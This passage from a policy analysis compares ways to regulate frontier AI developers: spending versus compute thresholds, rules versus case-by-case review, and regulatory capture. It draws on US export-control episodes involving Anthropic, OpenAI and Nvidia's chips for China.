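Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies rather than distinguishing between models. A law would cover any company that spends more than a set amount on advanced AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year, and its rules would apply to the company's activities as a whole. Ball co-wrote the proposal before joining the White House's science and technology office.

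One argument for supervising AI developers, rather than approving individual models, is an analogy with banking. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it usually stays the same after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because its products change constantly, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. An AI developer can likewise change a model's safeguards in an afternoon. Some of the developer's risks, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a valuable algorithm, are unrelated to any particular model.

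Kaplan's finding strengthens the case for a spending threshold. A developer that learns to train a better model with a tenth of the computing power may drop below a compute threshold, but it will probably still spend billions on research. A spending threshold would also need fewer updates than one based on technical details, and start-ups could easily tell that it did not apply to them. California partly follows this approach by reserving its strictest duties for developers with high revenue, though revenue is a worse measure than spending for a well-funded laboratory that has little to sell.

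A law can combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a rule that would cover all of a developer's risky activities once the developer had trained a single model with 10²⁶ operations. The rule would then also apply to the developer's smaller and more efficient models.

The obvious gap is a cheap but dangerous model from a company below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for a world in which many small developers can build models that help make biological weapons. They argue that the largest developers would still need supervision, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. That is true, but a government that learned a small firm had a dangerous model could act only through some emergency power.

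A spending threshold also does not determine which releases the government should examine. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer should make regular disclosures and report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whether or not the developer calls the result a new model. Anthropic would clearly have had to report Fable 5. Whether it would have had to report a small update a month later that made the model slightly better at finding software flaws is less clear, and the developer would have to make that judgment first.

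## Which approach can developers predict?

Lawyers call a law a rule if its content is fixed in advance, and a standard if its content is left to whoever applies it. A fixed criterion for AI models is a rule, and a discretionary trigger is close to a pure standard. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) applies the choice between rules and standards to frontier AI and cites an economic analysis by Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School.

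Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, uses water pollution as an example. Lawmakers can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, but somebody has to study those substances first. Or they can ban "hazardous" releases and leave a court to decide afterwards which ones were hazardous. Every factory then has to guess whether its own waste is hazardous, and the court has to decide again in each case. The study is worth its cost if thousands of factories face the question, but probably not if only three do.

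In this analysis, how much people understand in advance matters, whatever the wording of the law. If everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study, the vague ban works almost like a list. The NSA's classified threshold is the opposite case because it is a rule for the NSA but a standard for a developer who cannot see it. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out that most staff at AI labs have no security clearance, so the engineers building a model may not know the threshold even if their company has been told it.

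Kaplow also warned against assuming that standards fit individual cases better than rules do, because officials with limited time will not consider every relevant fact. The June order against Anthropic was based entirely on officials' judgment, yet it treated a British government researcher the same as a Chinese spy.

### An invented example

Suppose a rule for AI models costs 100 to write and 1 each time the government applies it to a release. Case-by-case review costs 10 to set up and 8 per release. These numbers are invented, and the units don't matter. For *n* releases, the totals are:

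rule = 100 + *n*

review = 10 + 8*n*

Review and the rule cost the same when 7*n* = 90, or at about 13 releases. If the rule goes out of date after a year and developers release ten models in that time, review costs 90 and the rule costs 110.

Now suppose that uncertainty about each review costs developers and their customers another 3. Review then costs 10 + 11*n*, or 120 for ten releases, so the rule is cheaper. The break-even point falls to nine releases.

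| Releases before the rule is out of date | Rule | Review | Review, with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 50 | 65 |
| 10 | 110 | 90 | 120 |
| 20 | 120 | 170 | 230 |

An expected cost of 3 per release could come from a one-in-a-hundred chance of a shutdown that costs 300, rather than from a small cost on every release.

The example so far favors the rule because it assumes that the rule picks out the right models. If the rule delays some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, and these mistakes cost 2 per release, the rule costs 130 for ten releases and review is cheaper again. Reviewers make mistakes too, so the comparison depends on how many more the rule makes.

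### What these costs mean for frontier AI

The number of releases is small today but may grow. If the projections for models above 10²⁶ training operations hold, developers will release more than 50 a year between 2027 and 2030. In the example, a rule that lasted only one year would be far cheaper than review at that rate. But if the government wants to review only the few most capable models at any time, the number of reviews will stay low however many models the industry produces.

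However, criteria for AI go out of date quickly, as the compute thresholds have. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Faster progress brings more releases, which favours a rule, but it also makes the rule outdated sooner.

Each review takes a lot of work from a developer's engineers and several agencies, as it did in June. Writing a good rule also takes a lot of work, because nobody has yet found a measure of danger that is both reliable and easy to apply.

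The harm from uncertainty is the hardest to estimate, because much of it falls on customers around the world. In their August letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand), the five senators warned that it could also harm developers, who might delay releases or move resources away from frontier work. Precautions also have drawbacks, even if no second order comes. HSF Kramer (2026) noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality.

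Officials deciding between a rule and case-by-case review have little reason to count these losses, because the losses don't come out of their own budgets. In the example with ten releases, an agency that ignored uncertainty would put the cost of review at 90 and choose it, although the full cost was 120. This is probably the best economic reason to suspect that governments will rely on discretion too often.

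Kaplow noted that his analysis needs changing for licences, which settle what someone may do next. Deciding each case carefully is then worth more, and it matters less whether people have learned the law's details, since they will get an answer before they act. This is a point in favour of case-by-case review before release, because developers would not have to guess whether they may release a model.

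A developer spends much of its money before it has a finished model, so a review before release comes early enough to protect customers but too late to guide the investment. The June letter came too late to do either. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", based on no formal test or agreed threshold.

### Whether, what and how long

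A developer planning a release wants to know whether the government will review the model, what will satisfy the reviewers, and how long they will take. The trigger for a review determines only the first of these. The other two depend on the review procedure, so two review systems with the same trigger can differ greatly in how predictable they are.

| Trigger | Whether there will be a review | What will satisfy the reviewer | How long it will take |
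|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: training compute | Good: known before training | Poor: a count of operations sets no safety standard | Depends on a separate deadline |
| Fixed: score on a published test | Fair: known once the model exists | Good if the test also sets the pass mark | Fair: the developer can run the test first |
| Discretionary: "is informed" letter | Poor | Poor: the June letter had no criteria for lifting it | Poor: no end date |
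| Mixed: EU designation | Good above 10²⁵ operations, fair below | Fair: public duties in broad terms | Good: no approval needed before release |
| Mixed: encryption review | Good: published product categories | Fair | Good: 30 days, though BIS can stop the clock |
| Mixed: Executive Order 14409 | Poor, unless the developer asks | Poor: no published standard | Fair: 30 days with the government, then a partner stage with no limit |

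Developers can best predict whether a model will be reviewed under a rule based on compute. The executive order makes this hard to predict because, as the Congressional Research Service noted, it does not define a covered frontier model. Developers of open models may have the clearest answer. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported an exemption for them, but the text is unpublished, so officials can change it without telling anyone.

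The leading companies hardly need a threshold to predict a review. OpenAI and Anthropic already worked with government testers and must have expected officials to take an interest in their strongest models. A published threshold is more useful to a company just behind them, which may not know whether to set aside a month for a review.

In June, the leading companies mostly had trouble predicting what would satisfy the reviewers. Anthropic could not have known that officials would treat a single bypass as unacceptable, and OpenAI had not expected that each early customer would need their approval. A compute threshold would not have helped either company. The finished framework did not solve this problem, because the White House disclosed no testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

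Developers could predict the result of a review from a published pass mark, provided that officials treated it as final. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the published export limits, and the government restricted it anyway. If a system combines a fixed standard with the power to restrict additional cases, developers may not be able to rely on the standard.

Time is the easiest of the three to fix in advance. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners received it. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the President signed an order setting the period at 30. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for those 30 days in their release schedules.

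A company could plan more easily around a fixed 90-day review than around one that usually took 20 days and sometimes took 60, but it would probably prefer the second because it is shorter. The order's 30 days are reasonably short, so the open-ended partner stage is the bigger problem for planning.

### Can discretion be predictable?

Defenders of discretion can point out that a clear threshold may have little to do with danger. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is clear, but it missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A developer below it knows that the California law's frontier duties do not apply, but not how the federal government will respond if the model causes alarm. The less closely a fixed criterion tracks danger, the more often officials will want to act outside it. Some of the certainty a crude rule seems to offer is therefore false, because developers still cannot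 predict when officials will use emergency powers.

A rule that needs frequent changes causes a similar problem. A company might plan a training run when the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and finish it after the threshold has dropped to 10²⁵. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by announcing changes well ahead or applying the old threshold to models already in training, but the new threshold would then take longer to have any effect.

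Discretionary decisions can become fairly predictable as they accumulate. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care, which is a vague standard, but courts publish and explain their decisions, so a lawyer can compare a client's conduct with earlier cases and make a decent guess at the outcome. If officials published their reasons for each AI model they reviewed, later developers could make similar comparisons and would face much less uncertainty.

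BIS's private letters have not created such a body of precedent, because each recipient normally sees only its own letter. The technical limit in the H20 notice would have been useful to any chip designer, but BIS told only the recipients about it.

Publishing the letters would not be enough to let developers predict the government's decisions. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was public within four days. Other developers could learn from it that the government might shut down a model, but not which flaw would lead it to do so. HSF Kramer expected BIS's use of company-specific letters to make requirements more volatile and open to sudden reversal. The chip-design and ethane letters support this, since BIS withdrew them within weeks.

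The government could answer that companies learn a great deal informally, because officials brief the largest developers, testify in Congress and take phone calls. A firm that talks to officials every week will often know what worries them, but this does little to help firms without those contacts. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that firms left out of the briefing might not opt in to the review because they knew too little about it.

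Kaplow's theory predicts, roughly, that when learning the law is too burdensome, people decide what to do without learning it. Those with little to gain give up the activity, even if it would have been allowed, while those with a lot to gain accept the risk and go ahead. A voluntary review can therefore fail to attract either group.

The coalition that asked the White House in September to publish the framework wrote that the government had "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The coalition also wrote that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

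### Making review more predictable

The five senators asked the administration whether a company would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for decisions, and some form of reconsideration or appeal. Other parts of export law already use several of these protections, with mixed results.

Developers can better prepare for a review when the factors are published. BIS's nine factors for nuclear end uses and its January 2026 conditions for H200-class chips both leave the decision to officials, but applicants can see what evidence to collect. A list helps less if nobody knows how much each item counts, which is the problem with the EU's criteria for designating models.

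*From Principles to Rules* considers separately how specific a requirement should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards, which offers a way to keep such lists current. Congress could name the harms that justify holding back a model, such as substantial new help with cyberattacks. An agency could publish the factors it would weigh, and a technical body could write the tests and revise them every few months. Developers would then face frequent changes only in the tests, while the purpose of the review stayed the same.

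**Advisory opinions** let a company ask whether a rule applies before it commits itself. The "is informed" process began partly as such a service, and section 3 of the White House order revives the idea by letting developers ask whether a model still in development is covered. An early answer could keep a company from planning its launch on a wrong assumption, but it would have to be provisional because nobody knows exactly what a half-trained model will be able to do.

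BIS's opinions on cloud computing show why such advice is useful and where it falls short. The cloud industry relied on them for years, and a careful lawyer could have extended their reasoning to AI, as Harvard Law Review did when it pointed out that a user has only "potential access" to answers a model has not yet written. The June order took the opposite position without explanation. Advisory opinions would be more reliable if the agency could depart from them only by public notice and for future conduct, with a narrow exception for emergencies. The agency should also publish its opinions, with trade secrets removed, so that other companies can learn from them.

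Deadlines work best when missing them has an automatic consequence. An encryption exporter can usually go ahead if BIS does not object within 30 days, and a temporary 0Y521 control lapses if BIS does nothing for a year.

A deadline can also produce worse decisions, because reviewers who run out of time may object just to be safe or let a dangerous model through by default. This is a serious worry for AI because the Congressional Research Service found that the executive order relied on existing appropriations and left unclear what resources agencies would have for benchmarking. Under a 30-day limit with automatic approval, agencies would need enough testers to finish in time. Congress could allow one extension for a stated reason. This would make the timing less certain, but the developer would still know the latest possible decision date.

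Written reasons do the most to turn separate decisions into precedent. For example, every exporter can now read in BIS's Applied Materials order why assembling a machine abroad did not exempt it from US rules. But BIS explained this only years later, when it was punishing a breach.

Publishing the reasons for restricting an AI model may teach people how to misuse it. Officials could reduce this risk by giving the developer the details at once and publishing a general account after the problem is fixed, much as Anthropic did with Amazon's technique. Some evidence from intelligence agencies would have to stay secret for longer, but the D.C. Circuit has required the government to give companies the unclassified part of the evidence in other national security cases.

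Writing reasons also takes time. In the invented example, suppose the reasons add 1 to the cost of each review and reduce the cost of uncertainty from 3 to 1. Ten reviews then cost 10 + 10 × (8 + 1 + 1) = 110, the same as the rule. Later reviews might cost less, since officials could reuse their earlier reasoning and developers could fix known problems before submitting a model.

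## Which approach is more open to capture and favouritism?

When officials do not have to give reasons, it is hard to predict their decisions or tell whose interests they serve. An industry may steer regulation to suit itself at the public's expense, which is regulatory capture. A firm may use regulation to hold back a rival, and politicians may reward companies that please them and punish those that don't, whatever the rest of the industry wants. Fixed criteria are mostly vulnerable to lobbying by groups of companies, because companies fight over a rule before it takes effect. Discretionary triggers are also vulnerable to this, and they make it much easier to favour or punish a single company.

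### What counts as capture

The classic theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Regulation can keep out new competitors or hold back substitute products. A few companies that each stand to gain millions will work harder to get it than millions of customers who each lose a little will work to stop it.

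Even a fixed number in a statute can reflect who lobbied for it, as one of Stigler's examples shows. In the early 1930s American states set maximum weights for trucks, and the railways wanted these limits kept low. Stigler found that the limits tended to be higher in states where many farmers had trucks, and in states where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, where trucks competed poorly.

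Stigler's theory makes it tempting to see capture everywhere, since most rules help somebody. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter test in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone who alleges capture should show that:

- the decision went against the public interest, which the accuser has to define
- the industry intended this and acted to bring it about
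- the industry's actions caused the decision, which would otherwise have been different

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. Four episodes from 2025 and 2026 have led to accusations of capture or favouritism, but none clearly passes the whole test.

### Amazon's warning

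Amazon, whose report led to the June order, had mixed interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but it also sells AI models of its own.

Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, and he did so that day. He reportedly added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, a Reuters report based on one source, likewise describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns.

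Little of this is on the record. Anthropic has confirmed that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security and that it does not disclose those conversations. S&P Global reported that Kessler denied to Congress that the order was based on a phone call, but would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. His denial is compatible with the press accounts, because a call can prompt an evaluation that then becomes the basis for an order.

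The evidence that Amazon's report caused the order is fairly strong, since officials acted on it within about a day. The order may also have harmed the public, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work. But there is no good evidence that Amazon wanted the order. It stood to lose money as an investor in Anthropic and as a cloud company that offers Anthropic's models to customers. If Jassy did warn Bessent about every developer's models, he is unlikely to have been trying to single out Anthropic. Amazon had also told Anthropic about the flaw, as a responsible tester should.

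The five unnamed companies had a motive to exaggerate if they were Anthropic's competitors, but their calls were unremarkable if they were banks worried about their own networks. Officials can act on such calls by private letter without outsiders learning who made them.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic had been on bad terms with the administration for months before June. In October 2025, David Sacks accused it of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" over its lobbying for AI regulation. The Pentagon dispute followed, and within hours of Hegseth's ban in February 2026, Anthropic's rival OpenAI had endorsed the Pentagon's plans and urged competitors to do the same, according to Semafor. A federal judge later found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

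All of that is documented, but no public evidence shows that the June letter was part of the same feud. Just Security found it unclear why the government had restricted only Anthropic's models, and described the talk of targeting as speculation. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University Law School told Breaking Defense (2026) that the letter could help either side in the Pentagon lawsuits. Anthropic could cite it as a sign of unfair treatment, and the government as a sign that the company is risky.

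An unnamed official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any that did would have to go through the administration. Another unnamed official said the order was specific to how Anthropic had responded to the government's concerns, and that officials were unlikely to extend it to other companies, according to a summary carried with The Information's *Amazon's Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*.

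If the government issued the order because of the model's capability, the next model as strong as Mythos should get the same treatment regardless of who made it. If the reason was Anthropic's attitude, a more deferential company could release an equally dangerous model and keep it online. A source familiar with the government's thinking supported the second explanation, telling Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, objected to such reasoning in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, writing that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products or punish companies" that the White House considers irresponsible.

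Officials sent Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. Two weeks later they restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well, so they were not interested only in Anthropic, but they made a request to OpenAI instead of issuing an order. OpenAI had not yet released its model and agreed to wait, which explains part of the difference without favouritism. A fairer comparison would be a public OpenAI model with a similar flaw. The security experts who signed the open letter in June thought other leading models had the same weakness, and officials took no known action against those models. This is decent evidence of unequal treatment, though it does not establish a motive.

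Carpenter and Moss's test cannot settle this case, because politicians can punish a company without help from its industry. A more useful question is whether officials would have sent the same letter to a company they liked. Outsiders could answer that fairly easily if the government had published a criterion and tested every leading model against it.

### Who saw the framework

Officials reportedly briefed only a few large companies on the August review framework, which the White House declined to publish. Stan reported that more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed the September letter asking for its publication.

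Officials defended keeping the document secret by citing national security and saying it was still changing, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none for hiding how the programme works. The changes also seem to be a reason to publish the document, because companies that see each new version gain an advantage every time the rules change.

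The executive order directed officials to design the framework with AI developers, so consulting them was proper, but it did not direct officials to leave out smaller developers. Nolan reported that companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit those models for review.

The framework's content is harder to explain as capture by the largest developers, because the reported text burdens the leading closed developers and exempts open models. Stigler would expect the largest developers to want rules that burden newcomers.

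Nvidia benefits from that exemption because it is one of the main American developers of open models. Mitchell noted that its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before the briefing. She did not report that Huang asked for the exemption, and officials told the companies that they might later extend the framework to open models. There is good evidence of unequal access to the text, but little evidence that any company wrote the rules for its own benefit.

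### Nvidia and the price of a licence

The licences for Nvidia's H20 chip come closer to meeting the test. Huang had openly lobbied for permission to sell to China. The Financial Times reported that he met President Trump on August 6, 2025, and that the Commerce Department began granting H20 licences two days later. On August 11 Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue and that Huang had bargained him down to 15. AMD agreed to the same share for its own chip.

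Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected to receive 15 percent or more of H20 sales, but had published no regulation requiring the payment. The company thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of the chips in the following quarter. At 15 percent, the government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million.

ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payment is hardly voluntary if the licence depends on it, though the government could call it that.

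BIS said it restricted the chip because of the risk that it would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, and taking a share of the revenue does not reduce that risk. If the risk was still unacceptable in August, granting the licences went against the public interest. Lutnick argued for allowing the sales because they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That argument is respectable, but it would apply equally without a payment.

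Nvidia clearly intended to get the restriction eased, but it is unproved that its lobbying caused the change, because Washington was also negotiating a trade truce with Beijing. The case therefore meets one part of the test and arguably a second.

The law professor Fred McChesney described a different kind of bargain that may fit better. In his theory of rent extraction, politicians threaten a business with a costly rule, then accept something in exchange for not imposing it. The business gives something up only to keep what it already had. A discretionary trigger makes such threats easy, since an official can restrict one firm in a day and lift the restriction just as quickly, while a legislature would have to pass a bill and then repeal it.

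In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in ECRA to publish licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers to that list only after BIS had approved their chips.

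These totals do not show that Nvidia received special treatment. BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, though companies may ask for more than they expect to get. To detect favouritism, Congress would have to compare similar applications from different exporters and check who had spoken to officials about each.

Huang resigned that month in a scandal involving a Singaporean customer that investigators suspected of smuggling Nvidia's chips to China. Most of the reporting concerns the handling of smuggling investigations, not licensing, but one reported contact bears on Nvidia's access to BIS. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the New York Times, describes an August 2025 email in which Nvidia's general counsel told investigators that Kessler had given the company permission to contact them. According to a Commerce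 official, Kessler replied that investigators should handle the case strictly by the book. If the report is right, Nvidia had direct access to the official who oversees its licences, but nothing in the report shows that he granted a licence as a favour.

On the day Huang resigned, senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reported that Democrats were also examining how the administration had licensed the company's sales to China. The Democrats may find better evidence on causation than anyone has now.

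### Lobbying over thresholds

Companies lobby over fixed criteria too. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and technology companies lobbied against it. In November a political committee said it would campaign against one of the bill's sponsors, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. The committee's funders included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

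Governor Kathy Hochul asked for changes before she signed the bill in December, and the March 2026 amendments aligned its definitions with California's. The law no longer covers distilled models, and its revenue condition exempts many start-ups backed by venture capital firms.

Capture is a reasonable suspicion here, though the evidence is incomplete. The companies' intent is clear, and the gap for distilled models probably weakens the law. But Hochul also had a public reason for the change, since matching California's definitions saves companies from following two sets. She might have asked for it without any lobbying. If this was capture, it was the weak kind, because New York still regulates the largest developers.

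The Diffusion Rule, which covered exports of advanced chips and model weights, divided the industry. Nvidia condemned it as soon as the Biden administration announced it in January 2025. Microsoft asked for looser limits on some friendly countries, while Anthropic wanted the government to keep and tighten the chip controls. In May the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", as Just Security noted. Carpenter uses the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry gets regulation weakened or removed. Nvidia got the result it wanted, but the Trump administration had promised to cut regulation and might have dropped the rule anyway.

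The way the rule ended also shows a weakness of published criteria. The government left it in place for about 18 months without enforcing it. Officials who cannot quickly change a rule can still ignore it, and a company may find it easier to lobby for non-enforcement than for repeal.

### A public bargain or a private one

In both cases, outsiders could see what the companies had won. Anyone can compare the two versions of the New York law and ask why the later one leaves out distilled models. Companies that disagreed over the Diffusion Rule argued in public. An exemption in a published rule also helps every company that meets its terms, so lobbying for one gives a single firm less of an advantage than lobbying for a private licence.

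But making a bargain public does not help much if few people look at it. Few voters will read the definition of a frontier developer, while the companies affected will pay lawyers to study each word. The truck weight limits Stigler studied were public too. A badly drawn threshold can also exempt part of an industry for years, whereas a private favour may help one company for a few months. Publication therefore protects well against favouritism but only fairly modestly against lobbying by a whole industry.

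Safeguards against favouritism work better when something draws public attention. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. BIS could have written privately to Nvidia's customers, but it issued a rule that every exporter could read.

Defenders of case-by-case review reply, correctly, that officials need the industry's expertise under either approach. Anthropic is drafting its jailbreak scale with competitors because few people outside such companies know enough to do it. Whether the government turned the scale into a fixed criterion or gave it to reviewers as guidance, its drafters would have the same interest in how it scored their own products.

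The two approaches do differ in how officials receive that help. When officials write a rule, they can ask several companies for advice, publish that advice and let critics respond. When they review a single model, they depend heavily on its developer, which knows the model best and badly wants to release it. They may then ask its competitors for a second opinion, which can work well, as Amazon's discovery showed, but officials need to know when an adviser stands to gain from the answer.

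### Safeguards

Congress could require BIS to send each letter about an AI model to the relevant committees within a few days, with its reasons. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Congress can already obtain and publish such records, as Mast's committee did in November in what it called the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history. But that release depended on a chairman willing to embarrass an administration of his own party, and a standing duty to report to senior members of both parties would remove that dependence.

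Each letter could also require approval from several departments, as licence applications do. This would make it harder for a company to get its way by winning over one official. It would do much less to prevent political punishment, because all the department heads answer to the same President. In June 2026, one of the departments that would have had to approve the letter was fighting Anthropic in court. Officials who disagree should therefore be able to send Congress a written dissent.

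Independent testers would help most with claims of unequal treatment, since they could run the same tests on every company's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She is an expert, but Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. CAISI's independence is also open to question because it belongs to the department that issued the order. Ideally, neither the developer nor the department would choose the testers, and the testers would declare any income from AI companies. The main difficulty is that many of the best candidates already work for those companies.

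The government already keeps logs of lobbying in other fields. Since 1993, an executive order has required the White House office that reviews regulations to keep a public record of its contacts with outsiders about those regulations. The Federal Communications Commission generally requires anyone who lobbies it privately on a pending rule to file a summary within two working days. A similar log for AI models would have identified the five companies that called about Fable 5. Jassy reportedly spoke to officials at the White House and the Treasury, so the log would have to cover both as well as BIS.

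A public log could reveal a security flaw before anyone had fixed it, and some companies might stop reporting flaws if the log would name them. Officials could publish the date and subject of a contact first and the details once the flaw is fixed. For sensitive reports, they could give the names only to Congress. Some flaws might still go unreported, which is a real drawback when they are serious.

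Congress should also make clear that the ban on licence fees covers shares of revenue and contributions in kind. Anthropic's commitments of June 30 included a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The computing power may well be useful, and the company presented it as part of a long collaboration. But the company announced the offer on the day Lutnick lifted the controls and warned that he could restore them. If the government needs computing power to test models, it could ask every large developer to contribute under published terms, or pay for the computing itself.

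## Which approach is easier to evade?

A company that cannot change a rule by lobbying may still be able to design a product that falls outside it. Nvidia openly and legally did this twice with AI chips for China. BIS responded to the first redesign with a new rule and to the second with a private letter.

### Chips that fit under the limits

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send China any chip that reached two limits, one on data transfer rate and one on computation speed, according to Goodwin's *Sweeping New US Export Controls Target China's Semiconductor Industry* (2022). A chip that reached only one of them did not need a licence under this rule. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the transfer limit as 600 gigabytes per second to or from chips other than memory. For speed, BIS multiplied the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the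 number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits and needed a licence, because it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992, and its link to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second.

About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had a link of only 400 gigabytes per second. In the spring of 2023 it made the H800 by cutting the link on the stronger H100 from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The slower link was a handicap because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers could partly compensate by arranging the work so that chips spent less time waiting for each other. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

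BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the transfer limit. A chip now needed a licence if its speed score, which BIS renamed total processing performance (TPP), was 4,800 or more. BIS also began controlling weaker chips based on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a customer could have bought many small chips instead of a few large ones. The rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but within a week officials told Nvidia it applied to the company's chips immediately.

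Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. At that density, BIS's controls began at a TPP of 2,400, so the H20 was just over 1 percent below the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Controlled in October 2022? | Controlled in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
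| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

The H20 calculates at 15 percent of the H100's speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. It is much better suited to running a finished model. To produce each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, so memory bandwidth often matters more than calculation speed. Reading 37 gigabytes of weights takes about 11 milliseconds on an H100 and 9 on an H20. The H20's strength at running models became more important in late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer.

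The 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, so it let Nvidia sell the H20 however useful the chip turned out to be. BIS could still stop sales by letter, because its power to send one depends on a risk of forbidden use, not on a chip's specifications. In April 2025 it sent a letter covering the H20 and any other Nvidia chip with similar memory or link speeds. Nvidia could have designed another chip below those figures, but BIS could have restricted it by another letter the next day. Because a chip takes many months to design, that possibility alone is a strong deterrent.

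BIS was slow to use this advantage. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit so that China could use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The H20 letter came 16 months later. In that time BIS could also have added memory bandwidth to the published rule. Its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China limits both TPP, to 21,000, and memory bandwidth, to 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Pillsbury.

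BIS publishes a limit partly so that companies know what they may sell, and a company that stays below it has done what BIS asked, so it is a little unfair to call Nvidia's redesigns evasion. The rule fails only if the new product can still do what officials wanted to prevent. By that test, the A800 and H800 defeated most of the 2022 rule. The H20 undermined the 2023 rule less because it was a poor substitute for the H100 in training.

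### Renting the chips instead

These redesigns were at least easy to see, because Nvidia advertised the chips and published their specifications. Chinese companies could also rent chips that stayed abroad, which was less visible.

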